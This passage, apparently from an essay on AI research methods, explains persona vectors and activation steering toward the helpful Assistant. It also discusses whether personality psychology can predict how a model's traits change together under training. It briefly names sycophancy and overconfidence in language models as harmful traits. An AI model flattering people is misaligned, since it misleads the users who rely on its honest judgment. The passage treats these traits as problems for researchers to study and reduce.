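"Persona" has a similarly technical meaning. A persona vector is the difference between two averages of a model's activations. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) derived activation patterns for many character types and found that, in several models, these patterns vary mainly in how far the model is operating as its usual helpful Assistant. Steering towards the Assistant reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. Psychologists used a comparable statistical summary to arrive at the Big Five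 personality traits, but Lu and colleagues got their main dimension from the models' activations, not from a theory of human personality.

Psychology helps researchers choose what to look for. People already have words for sycophancy and overconfidence, and a good idea of why they are harmful. This contribution is modest, since a developer could make the same choice after reading some bad transcripts. Zhong's experiment used even less psychology, because the model received no description of good character.

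Psychological theory is most likely to help with predicting which traits will change together, which the corrected reward failed to solve. Personality psychologists have studied for decades how narrow habits group into broader traits in people. Researchers could use those findings to predict, for example, whether penalising flattery would also make a model less polite, then train the model and test whether that prediction was more accurate than one based on the model's activations. If it was, that would justify using the psychological theory in training. Questionnaire studies give some reason to expect otherwise, since language models' answers often do not group together as people's do.
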